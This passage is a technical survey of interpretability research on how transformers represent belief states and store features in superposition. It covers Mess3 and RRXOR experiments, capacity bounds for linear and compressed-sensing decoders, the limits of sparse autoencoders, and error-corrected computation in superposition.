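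This result makes much better use of a borrowed theory than a general remark that networks are redundant. The theory gave the position of every point from the source's probabilities alone, and the regression could choose and stretch the plane but couldn't rearrange the points within it. The outcome was also uncertain because the theory applies much less directly to transformers than to recurrent networks, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. A recurrent network passes a single running state from one token to the next and can't recover a distinction once it has dropped it, but a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which solves a related prediction task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

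Mess3 has one serious weakness as a test, which is that a network that kept only its next-letter probabilities would produce the same picture. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state 1), and the same formula holds for each of the other letters and its corresponding state. The next-letter probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal.

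The related task, RRXOR, removes this ambiguity. Its source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1 both after a complete group of three and after the first bit of a group. The observer's beliefs differ in the two cases, however, because once that next bit arrives, the bit after it is predictable only in the second case. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R², the share of variation accounted for, was 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² was 0.31).

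No single layer represented the RRXOR beliefs well, and the match appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined all the layers' activations into one list. They had expected the last layer to drop distinctions that don't affect the next bit. But the combined list gives the regression at least 256 numbers to fit at most 2,046 sequences of up to ten bits, so a good fit is weaker evidence here than for Mess3.

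Neither experiment showed how a network computes its beliefs. The update formula processes tokens one at a time, but a transformer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, process all positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) adjusted the theory for this restriction. They found that attention heads perform a partial, parallel version of the update, and that the adjusted equations predict both the attention patterns and the geometry.

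### One joint code or several separate ones

Most interesting sources have several parts that change at once. Suppose two three-state processes run side by side. A joint belief assigns a probability to each of the nine pairs of states, so it has eight free dimensions. If the observer's beliefs about the two processes are independent, each entry is the product of two separate probabilities, and the two separate beliefs, with two dimensions each, contain everything in the table. The joint code grows as a product and the separate codes as a sum:

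| Three-state processes | Dimensions of a joint code | Dimensions of separate codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3² − 1 = 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3³ − 1 = 26 | 6 |
| 5 | 3⁵ − 1 = 242 | 10 |

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which code a transformer learns. They combined three Mess3 processes with two Bloch Walk processes, for which beliefs also vary in two dimensions. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens. A token's label, such as 347, did not show that it stood for five separate outputs.

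They then counted how many perpendicular directions it took to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. Separate codes should need 10 and a joint code 135. The untrained network needed about 100, and the trained one levelled off at 11. This is arguably a cleaner test than the fractal, because counting dimensions involves no fitted decoder. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint code, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

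The five codes also occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. When Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, the five sets of activations took up 14 dimensions counted separately and 12 counted together, so they overlapped very little. The result held when each process depended on the outputs of those before it, because beliefs about the processes can remain independent once the observer has seen the tokens. Recurrent networks factored less sharply, and one with 64 dimensions needed about 16 to account for the same share of the variation.

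### Adding noise so that factoring loses information

Separate codes lose no information in these experiments, so Shai and colleagues next made the separate codes lossy. They replaced tokens with random ones at a fixed rate, which they varied from 0 to 0.5 between training runs. The observer can't tell which tokens are random, and this uncertainty links the processes.

A simpler case with two hidden coins shows why. Half the time, a report gives both faces correctly. Otherwise, it is one of the four possible reports, chosen at random. After the report "heads, heads", the probability that both coins show heads is 0.625, and each of the other three combinations has a probability of 0.125. Each coin shows heads with probability 0.75, so two separate codes would imply a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 that both do. The separate codes omit the fact that the report is either right about both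 coins or uninformative about both. The mutual information between the coins, here about 0.07 bits, measures this omitted dependence.

At every replacement rate, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At rates up to 0.05, they stayed close to that level. At 0.1 and above, they gradually spread into more dimensions, and they spread further at higher rates. Even at 0.5, the final pattern looked more like separate codes than a joint one. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring, even where it makes predictions worse.

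The early collapse is well supported, but there are simpler explanations for it. When the processes are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum of five terms, one for each process. A transformer's output layer computes such logarithms as weighted sums of the last activation, so a separate code for each process suits it particularly well. Training may also make the largest improvements before the small corrections for links between processes. A network could also store some of those corrections in the 5% of variation that the measure ignores.

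### Whether the network uses the beliefs

A successful regression shows that a linear decoder can extract information about the belief from the activations, but the network's later steps may not use that information. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the same network that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3 in 2024. They changed its activations by the amounts that the regression associated with a different belief, and checked whether the predicted letter probabilities changed to match. The regression recovered the triangle almost perfectly, with an error below 0.0001, but the changes had virtually no effect on the output.

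The cause lies in how regression assigns weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is

w = (covariance with the belief) / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which ordinary regression sets to zero. A direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.3 gets a weight of 0.3. One with variance 0.000001 and covariance 0.00001 gets a weight of 10, although the activations hardly vary along it. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of around 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the total squared weight. A tiny push along such a direction is enough to change the regression's answer, and the push is too small to affect the network.

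With a suitable penalty, the regression found directions that steered the output, and the squared error between the actual and intended probabilities fell from 0.21 to 0.002. But the penalised regression was about 40 times less accurate at recovering beliefs, and its triangle was visibly distorted. So the network uses something close to the belief, but the near-perfect triangle recovered without the penalty depends largely on directions that don't affect the output. Even successful steering can't distinguish beliefs from next-letter probabilities in Mess3, because changing one changes the other.

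Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Beliefs in feedback* that separate codes serve different functions. They trained transformers on pairs of processes that respond to each other's outputs, then replaced the belief about one process with a belief taken from a different sequence. In their main example, this moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those that would be correct for the new belief. The same replacement did not steer predictions effectively for some other processes.

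All these networks were small and had trained on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six pretrained language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear regression on the models' activations recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99 on held-out positions. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the correct next-token probabilities did. Implanting a different belief shifted the models' predictions towards those it implied, but implanting a random belief did not produce that shift. The researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well, and they could not establish whether the extra information affects predictions beyond the next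 token.

Natural language is a harder case because nobody knows its hidden process, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs. Shai and colleagues (2024) expect that a realistic source would require more belief dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network that represents such beliefs would have to compress them. Encoding each part of the process separately would take far fewer dimensions, but only to the extent that language consists of parts that are nearly independent given the text so far.

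## How many features a layer can hold, and which decoder can read them

The number of features a layer can hold in superposition depends on how much interference the decoder can tolerate. This number is easiest to calculate when the feature directions are random.

### Interference between random directions

Suppose a layer has d dimensions and m possible features, of which k are active on a given input. Each feature is assigned a random direction of length 1, whose d entries are each 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two directions is their dot product, a sum of d terms that are each 1/d or −1/d with equal probability. The overlap therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

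A weighted sum along an inactive feature's direction picks up one such overlap from every active feature. If all k are active at strength 1, their variances add, and the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d). Suppose the decoder reports a feature as active whenever its readout exceeds ½. With a million possible features in 4,096 dimensions, and treating the interference as bell-shaped, we get:

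| Active features k | Standard deviation of interference | Expected false reports per input |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.070 | 0.0000004 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 690 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 23,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.500 | 160,000 |

Having more possible features doesn't increase the size of the interference, but it creates more chances for a false report. With k features active in d dimensions, the probability of a false report for each inactive feature falls roughly as e^(−d/8k). Keeping the expected number of false reports below one across m possible features therefore takes about 8k ln m dimensions, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 20 active features out of a million, that is about 2,200 dimensions.

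This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that active features are equally strong and unrelated to one another. A feature active at strength 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from interference of 0.07, even with only 20 other features active.

### What small trained networks do

Training need not leave the directions random. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

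h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. The decoder reads the features using the same directions and an adjustable offset b. Training minimises each feature's squared error, weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

One set of experiments used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, at every sparsity level, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and left out the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were always active. As the features became sparser, the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones, until all 20 overlapped.

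The loss for an input with a single feature active at strength 1 explains the difference. Adding up over all the features that could be the active one gives

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents features better, and the second grows with interference. If wᵢ·wⱼ is negative, the ReLU removes the interference without adding to the loss. A negative offset can also remove small positive interference, but it weakens the true signal. Without the ReLU, interference of either sign adds to the loss, and storing more features than dimensions never lowers it.

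Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case, which has two on-or-off features in one dimension with directions 1 and −1. The activation is h = f₁ − f₂, and the decoder returns ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It fails only when both features are active and cancel. If each is active with probability p, independently of the other, the decoder explains

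R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

of each feature's variance, which is 95% for p = 0.05. The best linear decoder explains 50% at any level of sparsity, because half the variation in h always comes from the other feature.

In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

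where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and two features pointing in opposite directions score ½ each. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions). The networks switched abruptly between shapes. When five features formed a pentagon in two dimensions, making one of them about 2.5 times rarer than the others caused a switch to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped.

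Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly peculiar to their model, and later work supports this. According to Shi and colleagues, a related model by Scherlis and colleagues, which uses a different loss, often forms one large block of overlapping features instead of the small shapes seen in the ReLU model. In the Scherlis model, sharing dimensions can help only if a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much it is dominated by rare large values, exceeds 3. An on-or-off feature meets this condition if it is active on fewer than about 21% of inputs. Both models link superposition to sparsity, so that link is a more robust prediction than any particular shape.

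Interference also depends on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that tended to occur together took perpendicular directions when there was room and merged into one direction when there wasn't, while features that never occurred together took opposite directions. A trained network can therefore have less interference on typical inputs than a network with random feature directions.

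Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition. Suppose two perpendicular features each line up with one neuron. If we rotate both features' directions together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are still perpendicular, so they don't interfere.

### Compressed sensing: how few dimensions are enough

Compressed sensing is a signal-processing method for recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums. If A is the matrix of feature directions and z is the list of feature strengths, the activation is x = Az. When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists produce the same activation, and the standard decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

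This decoder recovers the feature that a weighted sum and a ReLU missed in the triangle example, where strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0 gave the activation (0.8, 0.35). Because the three directions cancel, every list of strengths that produces this activation has the form (1 + t, 0.4 + t, t). The strengths can't be negative, so t is at least 0, and the total, 1.4 + 3t, is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct strengths. Like any other decoder, it fails when all three strengths are 1.

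Candès, Tao, Donoho and others established in 2006 that, with suitable directions, this decoder recovers every list with at most k nonzero entries exactly, using on the order of

d = k log(m/k)

dimensions. Counting shows why the logarithm appears. There are about 2³³⁷ ways to choose 20 features out of a million, so an activation that identifies the choice has to carry at least 337 bits. If each dimension reliably carries two bits, that takes at least 169 dimensions. The number of bits grows roughly as k log(m/k), so for a fixed number of bits per dimension, compressed sensing comes within a constant factor of the minimum.

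The condition on the directions resembles the minimum distance of an error-correcting code. Two lists with k nonzero entries each differ in at most 2k places, so if the encoder roughly preserves the length of every list with up to 2k nonzero entries, no two permitted lists end up close together. Random directions very probably satisfy this condition, but Shi and colleagues point out that it has to be checked for a trained network.

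### The cost of linear decoding

Minimising a total over a million possible strengths takes many steps, whereas a neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum and apply a simple function to it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, bound the number of dimensions a layer needs if weighted sums must recover the features' strengths. They give each feature a representation direction aᵢ, which it adds to the activation, and a possibly different readout direction bᵢ. For every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1, each readout bᵢ·x must be within a fixed error ε of the true strength. They prove that, for m features, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

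The number of dimensions needed grows with the square of k because the readout must succeed on every input. Overlaps with random signs mostly cancel, so the interference from k typical features is about √(k/d). In the worst case, all k overlaps have the same sign and the total is at least about k/√d. Keeping that below ε takes more than k²/ε² dimensions. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 20 typical features produce interference of about 0.07 in a given readout. The 20 features that overlap most with that readout produce about 1.4, which is more than the feature being read would produce.

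That argument shows that random directions need the square, but a cleverer arrangement might avoid it. Garg and colleagues rule this out in four steps:

1. Arrange the responses bᵢ·aⱼ in a table with m rows and m columns. Each feature has to register in its own readout, so the diagonal entries are close to 1. Every response passes through d dimensions, so the table has rank at most d.
2. A theorem by Alon states that a table of low rank with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry elsewhere. Applied to parts of the table, this means that if d is too small, every group of about m/(4k + 1) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
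3. If every group of that size contains such a pair, the pairs must be numerous. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, implies that some readout receives interference of this size from at least 2k features.
4. At least k of those interfere with the same sign. An input that activates exactly those k produces an error larger than ε.

For a million possible features, the two formulas compare as follows, with natural logarithms and the constant factors left out:

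| Active features k | Any decoder, k ln(m/k) | Linear decoder, k² ln m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 61 | 350 |
| 20 | 216 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 920 | 138,000 |

The constants left out of the table are large enough to matter. In simulations, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds a constant of about 2 for compressed sensing, which would raise the requirement from 216 dimensions to about 430. The explicit construction by Garg and colleagues, with an error of up to ½, would need about 90,000 dimensions rather than 5,500. The table is therefore a reliable guide to how the requirements grow, but not to whether a particular model is wide enough.

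The linear result is still favourable to superposition. For a fixed number k of active features, doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of features that fit, so the limiting factor is how many features are active at once rather than how many exist.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and a ReLU to each readout doesn't reduce the worst-case requirement. For on-or-off features, the decoder must output a higher value whenever the feature is on than whenever it is off. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so it can separate the two cases only if the weighted sum already did. Avoiding the square requires a decoder that decodes several features together, as compressed sensing does.

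### Why the guarantees seem to conflict

The ReLU makes superposition possible in the toy models but makes no difference in the theorem. Shi and colleagues explain such disagreements by sorting results according to the decoder, the distribution of the features and the permitted error.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Error measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average over uncorrelated features of equal variance | Mean squared error | Explains at most d/m of the variance |
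| Linear | Every input with at most k active features of limited strength | Fixed error on each feature | About k² log m dimensions |
| Linear, then ReLU | Two independent on-or-off features in one dimension | Mean squared error | Explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance |
| Sparse optimisation | Every input with at most k active features | No error | About k log(m/k) dimensions, with suitable directions |
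| Unrestricted | Any chosen set of inputs | No error | Needs a different activation for each input |

The first row has a million features in 4,096 dimensions. If 20 are active at a time, comparing each random-direction readout with ½ makes almost no mistakes, even though the best linear decoder explains only 0.4% of the variance on average. The explained variance is low because it is averaged over all inputs, and each feature is active on only one input in 50,000. This gives the feature a variance of 0.00002, far below the interference's variance of 0.005. Yet the interference rarely comes close to ½, while the feature reaches 1 when it is active. A researcher who measured only R² would wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't contain the feature.

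None of these guarantees applies exactly to a language model. The k² requirement covers combinations of features that may never occur in text, so it is probably too pessimistic. The estimate of 8k ln m assumes that features occur independently, which they don't. Nobody knows m or k for a real model, and both depend on what counts as a feature.

### Why a near-optimal arrangement proves little

If training arranges features efficiently, we might expect their overlaps to be close to the smallest possible. A lower bound on the overlap makes this testable. Scale every readout so that it responds to its own feature with exactly 1, and take the average of the squared responses to all other features. This average is at least

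(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

The proof again uses the table of responses. Its diagonal adds up to m and its rank is at most d, so its squared entries total at least m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) remaining entries gives the bound.

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the lower bound on the average squared overlap is 0.0002431. Random directions average 1/d, or 0.0002441, which is only 0.4% higher. Like Shannon's randomly chosen codes, they are close to ideal without any design, so a trained code coming close to the bound is not evidence of learned structure.

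*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that distance from the bound measures how unevenly the features share the available dimensions. Each feature has a leverage between 0 and 1, and the leverages add up to d. A feature with leverage h has a total squared interference of 1/h − 1 under its best readout. The average interference equals the bound exactly when all features have the same leverage. A useless code can meet this condition. For example, if we use each of d perpendicular directions for two different features, every feature has a leverage of ½ and the code meets the bound exactly, but no decoder can tell the two features in a pair apart.

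Borobia and colleagues measured 40 trained matrices from five families of models: 24 sparse-autoencoder dictionaries and 16 output matrices from a language model's layers. Under the best linear readout, the average squared interference was between 1.0055 and 1.2018 times the bound. For seven random matrices of matching shapes, it was at most 1.0005 times the bound. Every trained matrix was therefore further from the optimum than the random ones, the opposite of what we would expect if training arranged features efficiently.

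Fitting an autoencoder might cause the unevenness, so Borobia and colleagues used the same recipe to make dictionaries from a trained model and from a copy with random weights. The random copy's dictionaries were close to the bound, at 1.0038 to 1.0065, and the trained model's were further from it in all ten layers. This suggests that the unevenness reflects something the model learned, although the comparison covers only one model. Dictionary entries that never become active could also distort the scores, because the method scores the matrix without accounting for how the model uses it.

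In experiments with small networks, the results depended heavily on the training loss. Networks trained on squared error ended up at 19 to 32 times the bound, and a linear threshold could no longer read their worst feature reliably once two features were active. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, came within 0.1% of the bound. Untrained codes were also close to the bound, so Borobia and colleagues compared the two by calculating how many features can be active before a linear threshold must fail for some feature. At 200 dimensions the limit was about 8 for the trained codes and 6 for the untrained ones, an improvement that was barely visible in their distance from the bound. The ratio of the trained limit to the untrained one fell from 1.42 at 50 dimensions to 1.18 at 400.

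### What linear probes and sparse autoencoders recover

A linear probe is a weighted sum fitted to labelled examples to read one feature. Its weights estimate the feature's readout direction, which need not resemble the direction the feature adds to the activation. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1). The readouts (1, −1) and (0, 1) then recover both perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's representation. The representation directions are 45 degrees apart, and the readout directions are 135 degrees apart.

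Garg and colleagues construct more extreme codes, in which all the representation directions nearly coincide and each feature's readout is nearly perpendicular to its own representation. If the representation and readout vectors must all have length close to 1, each feature's two vectors have to align. For real activations, though, similar probe directions aren't good evidence that two features are related. A probe's direction may also be the wrong one to add to an activation to change the model's behaviour. For example, the regressions that recovered beliefs from the Mess3 network didn't steer it.

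A sparse autoencoder has to learn the feature directions without labels and also estimate how strongly each one is present in an activation. Its first half, the encoder, estimates these strengths in one step, usually with a weighted sum, an offset and a ReLU. Its second half rebuilds the activation as a sum of dictionary directions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the one-step estimate as trading some precision for speed. Sparse coding, the slower alternative, solves a new optimisation problem for each activation. The exact guarantees of compressed sensing apply to sparse coding but not to the encoder.

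The triangle makes the loss of precision visible. An iterative decoder starts with the one-step estimate, rebuilds the activation from it, applies the same readouts to whatever is left over, and adds the results to the estimate, replacing negative values with zero. With true strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0, it proceeds as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the one-step estimate) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
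| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0 |

In the first round, interference from A keeps the decoder from detecting B. After subtracting its estimate of A, the decoder can detect B and use its estimate of B to correct its estimate of A. A single weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't do this, because the correction depends on which features are active.

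*Stop Probing, Start Coding* compared an iterative decoder called FISTA with sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery jumps to nearly perfect once the number of dimensions passes a threshold. FISTA showed this jump close to the predicted threshold. Sparse autoencoders didn't, and their recovered features correlated with the true ones at only 0.2 to 0.5, even with far more dimensions than the theory requires. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) likewise concludes that simple sparse autoencoders can't recover features as well as compressed sensing allows.

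The one-step encoder is probably only part of the cause. In another experiment, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* finds that the bottleneck is the learned dictionary rather than the encoder. If the dictionary directions are wrong, more careful decoding won't recover the true features. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap due to the encoder alone disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse code for every activation.

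Researchers can't measure either fault directly in a language model because they don't know its true features, and the usual indirect measures are weak. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders whose directions were kept close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own directions.

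A better decoder isn't necessarily a better description of the network. If only an iterative method can recover a feature, the next layer can't read it in one step, although several layers in succession might. Even when features are easy to read linearly, Garg and colleagues point out that a layer with d neurons has only d readouts, so it can't extract a million features one by one and must do more with the code than extract individual features.

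## Computing with overlapping codes and removing the interference

A layer can hold many more features than it has neurons, but later layers have to compute with those features as well as read them. Each computation starts from readings that contain interference and writes its results into another overlapping code, which adds more interference. Unless something removes this interference, it should swamp the features within a few layers.

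### How interference builds up

Take a layer with 10,000 dimensions and 100,000 possible features in random directions, 20 of them active at strength 1. A linear readout of an inactive feature should return 0, but typically returns something around 0.045 in size. Suppose the next layer reads every feature in this way and writes all the readings along a new set of random directions. Each false reading is tiny, but there are almost 100,000 of them. Their squares add up to about 200, against 20 for the real features, so most of what the layer writes is noise. If every layer does the same, the false readings grow as follows:

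| Layer | Typical false reading, no correction | Typical false reading, threshold at ½ after each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.045 |

With m features in d dimensions, each layer that reads features and writes new ones multiplies the interference by roughly √(1 + m/d), so interference grows faster the more heavily a network uses superposition. The interference does not grow when the residual stream carries an activation forward unchanged.

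A threshold stops the interference from growing because 0.045 is far below ½. Every reading becomes exactly 0 or 1 again, so no interference carries over to the next layer. Digital repeaters on long communication lines likewise regenerate each pulse instead of amplifying it together with its noise. Borobia and colleagues note that when features outnumber dimensions, a linear readout can't return all their strengths exactly, but a threshold can still recover exactly which features are active. The threshold also turns a true strength of 0.4 into 0, so the method suits features that are either on or off.

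Applying a threshold to each of 100,000 features takes 100,000 neurons, and a network with that many would not need superposition. The correction therefore has to work on the 10,000 neurons that hold the compressed code.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to do this for Boolean circuits, which are layers of simple gates that combine features with values of 0 or 1. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A single neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x + y − 1) gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs this way would take 499,500 neurons.

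Their construction uses the same neurons for every pair, so it needs far fewer of them. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it is active whenever at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read off "x₁ AND x₂", we average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, which form 499,500 pairs, and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's subset contains any given input with probability 0.05. About 25 subsets then contain both x₁ and x₂. If only these two inputs are active, all 25 neurons output 1, so the average is 1. If only x₁ and x₃ are active, the average is about 0.05, because about one in twenty of the 25 subsets also contains x₃. If only x₃ and x₄ are active, the average is about 0.0025.

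In this example, each input arrives separately. If the inputs are in superposition, the neurons must use linear readings of them, and the layer needs to be wider because those readings contain interference. For m inputs, the paper's abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3) and one of its theorems gives √m, both ignoring logarithmic factors.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains all these ANDs in linearly readable form. A probe can therefore find "x₁ AND x₂" in a network that has never used it. They suggest this may explain why researchers have successfully probed language models for arbitrary logical combinations of concepts. The result is another reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence that a network uses a feature.

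The outputs of one layer can serve as inputs to the next only if there is also a gap between on and off values. Hänni and colleagues show this with points in a square, where one feature is "right of the centre line" and the other is "above the centre line". A threshold can read each feature perfectly. But some points lie arbitrarily close to both lines, on either side, and no single layer of neurons can separate the points that have both features from those that don't. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every reading to be within a small error ε of 0 or 1.

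### Rounding an activation back to a permitted pattern

A layer of ANDs increases ε, so Hänni and colleagues follow each one with an error-correction layer. It takes in an activation that represents up to about d^(3/2) features, with interference of about 1/√d in each reading, and returns the same features with less interference. It works in three steps:

1. Read every feature linearly, errors included.
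2. Write each reading to that feature's own random set of neurons, with a random sign of +1 or −1 on each. If at most s features are active, each set contains about √(d/s) neurons.
3. Round the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

The first two steps are both weighted sums, so the network can combine them into a single matrix and never needs a neuron for each feature. Only the third step is nonlinear. A handful of ReLUs per neuron can build the rounding function, which is a staircase with flat steps and short ramps between them. It rounds correctly if the total is within 1/3 of the right whole number:

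| Correct value | Value before rounding | Value after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

This is error correction in the engineer's sense, and the codewords are the sums of a few features' neuron sets. Like Hamming's code, it can produce a wrong result when the error exceeds the tolerance. This happens in the last row, where the layer turns an ambiguous 0.7 into a clean but wrong 1.

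The step can fail through interference or through collision. Interference is the more serious limit, and it also explains the exponent 3/2. If the number of active features is small and fixed, each feature writes to about √d neurons, so each neuron receives readings of about m/√d features. Each reading is off by about 1/√d, with a random sign, so the errors at one neuron add up to about

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4).

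This stays below a fixed tolerance only if m is at most some fixed fraction of d^(3/2). A collision occurs when three or more active features push the same neuron in the same direction, so the correct total is at least 3 but rounding cuts it to 2. Collisions are rare. With 20 active features and 10,000 neurons, they should affect about one neuron at most, and the damage to any one feature is small because its other neurons are unaffected.

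A network of width d that alternates the two kinds of layer can emulate a circuit with about d^(3/2) features per layer. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit, and the circuit's depth can be any polynomial in its width. This guarantee holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

These results describe how the requirements grow, but the constants matter a great deal at realistic sizes. Suppose four features are active and we want the typical error at a neuron to be a fifth of the tolerance, so that hardly any neuron rounds wrongly. A rough calculation for this recipe gives m = d^(3/2)/450, which exceeds d only in layers wider than about 200,000 neurons. Choosing better constants or accepting some wrong neurons would lower that figure, but the theorem doesn't show that this kind of correction is practical in a layer of a few thousand neurons.

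### Writing each feature to fewer neurons

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compute nearly as many features as the square of the number of neurons. Their main change is to write each feature to only about log m neurons instead of √d. A feature's reading is the average over those neurons. Most inactive features share no neurons with an active one, so most readings are exactly right and a few are off by about 1/log m.

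The simplest case is a layer that only rearranges its features, turning each one into another. The layer reads all m features, rearranges them and writes them back to n neurons, and again all of this combines into one n × n matrix. Suppose there are a million features, each written to k = 20 neurons, and one is active. Each neuron receives readings of mk/n features, and each of those readings is false by k/n on average. The average false signal at a neuron is therefore mk²/n²:

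| Neurons n | Features written to each neuron | Average false signal |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 80,000 | 250 | 0.06 |
| 40,000 | 500 | 0.25 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Halving the number of neurons quadruples the false signal, because it doubles both the number of features at each neuron and the chance of overlap. The number of neurons must therefore grow as the square root of the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor.

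Two ReLU layers then remove the noise. The first replaces each value x with y = ReLU(x − ¼), and the second replaces y with 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Together they map any value up to ¼ to 0 and any value from ¾ upwards to 1. Values in between are only stretched apart, so the construction has to keep the noise below ¼ at every neuron.

To compute an AND, Adler and Shavit give each output its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. Both inputs write to that channel, and each neuron in it computes ReLU(x + y − 1). The next matrix averages over the channel and writes the answer to a fresh random set of neurons, and the network applies a threshold again. The first ReLU removes noise from imperfect readings of the inputs, and the second threshold has to remove noise from overlap between channels. Averaging reduces the effect of a neuron that is active by mistake, because that neuron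 is only one of many in its channel.

Output channels work badly for an input that feeds many ANDs, because the input has to write to all their channels and so overlaps with almost every other input. Adler and Shavit set the limit at m′^(1/4) outputs, where m′ is the number of ANDs. Two inputs that each write to that many channels share about log m′ neurons by chance, which is as many as a real channel contains. For inputs above the limit, they assign each input a random set of neurons and read the ANDs from the overlaps between sets, much as Hänni and colleagues do. Pairs with one input above the limit and one below it need a third method, which includes a gate that detects when two inputs above the limit are active together.

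In total, a constant times √m′ log m′ neurons is enough to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs. The random construction occasionally fails, so the designer tests the network on every pair of inputs and starts again if any pair gives a wrong answer. A network that passes computes every AND exactly, and any number of these networks can be chained without accumulating errors.

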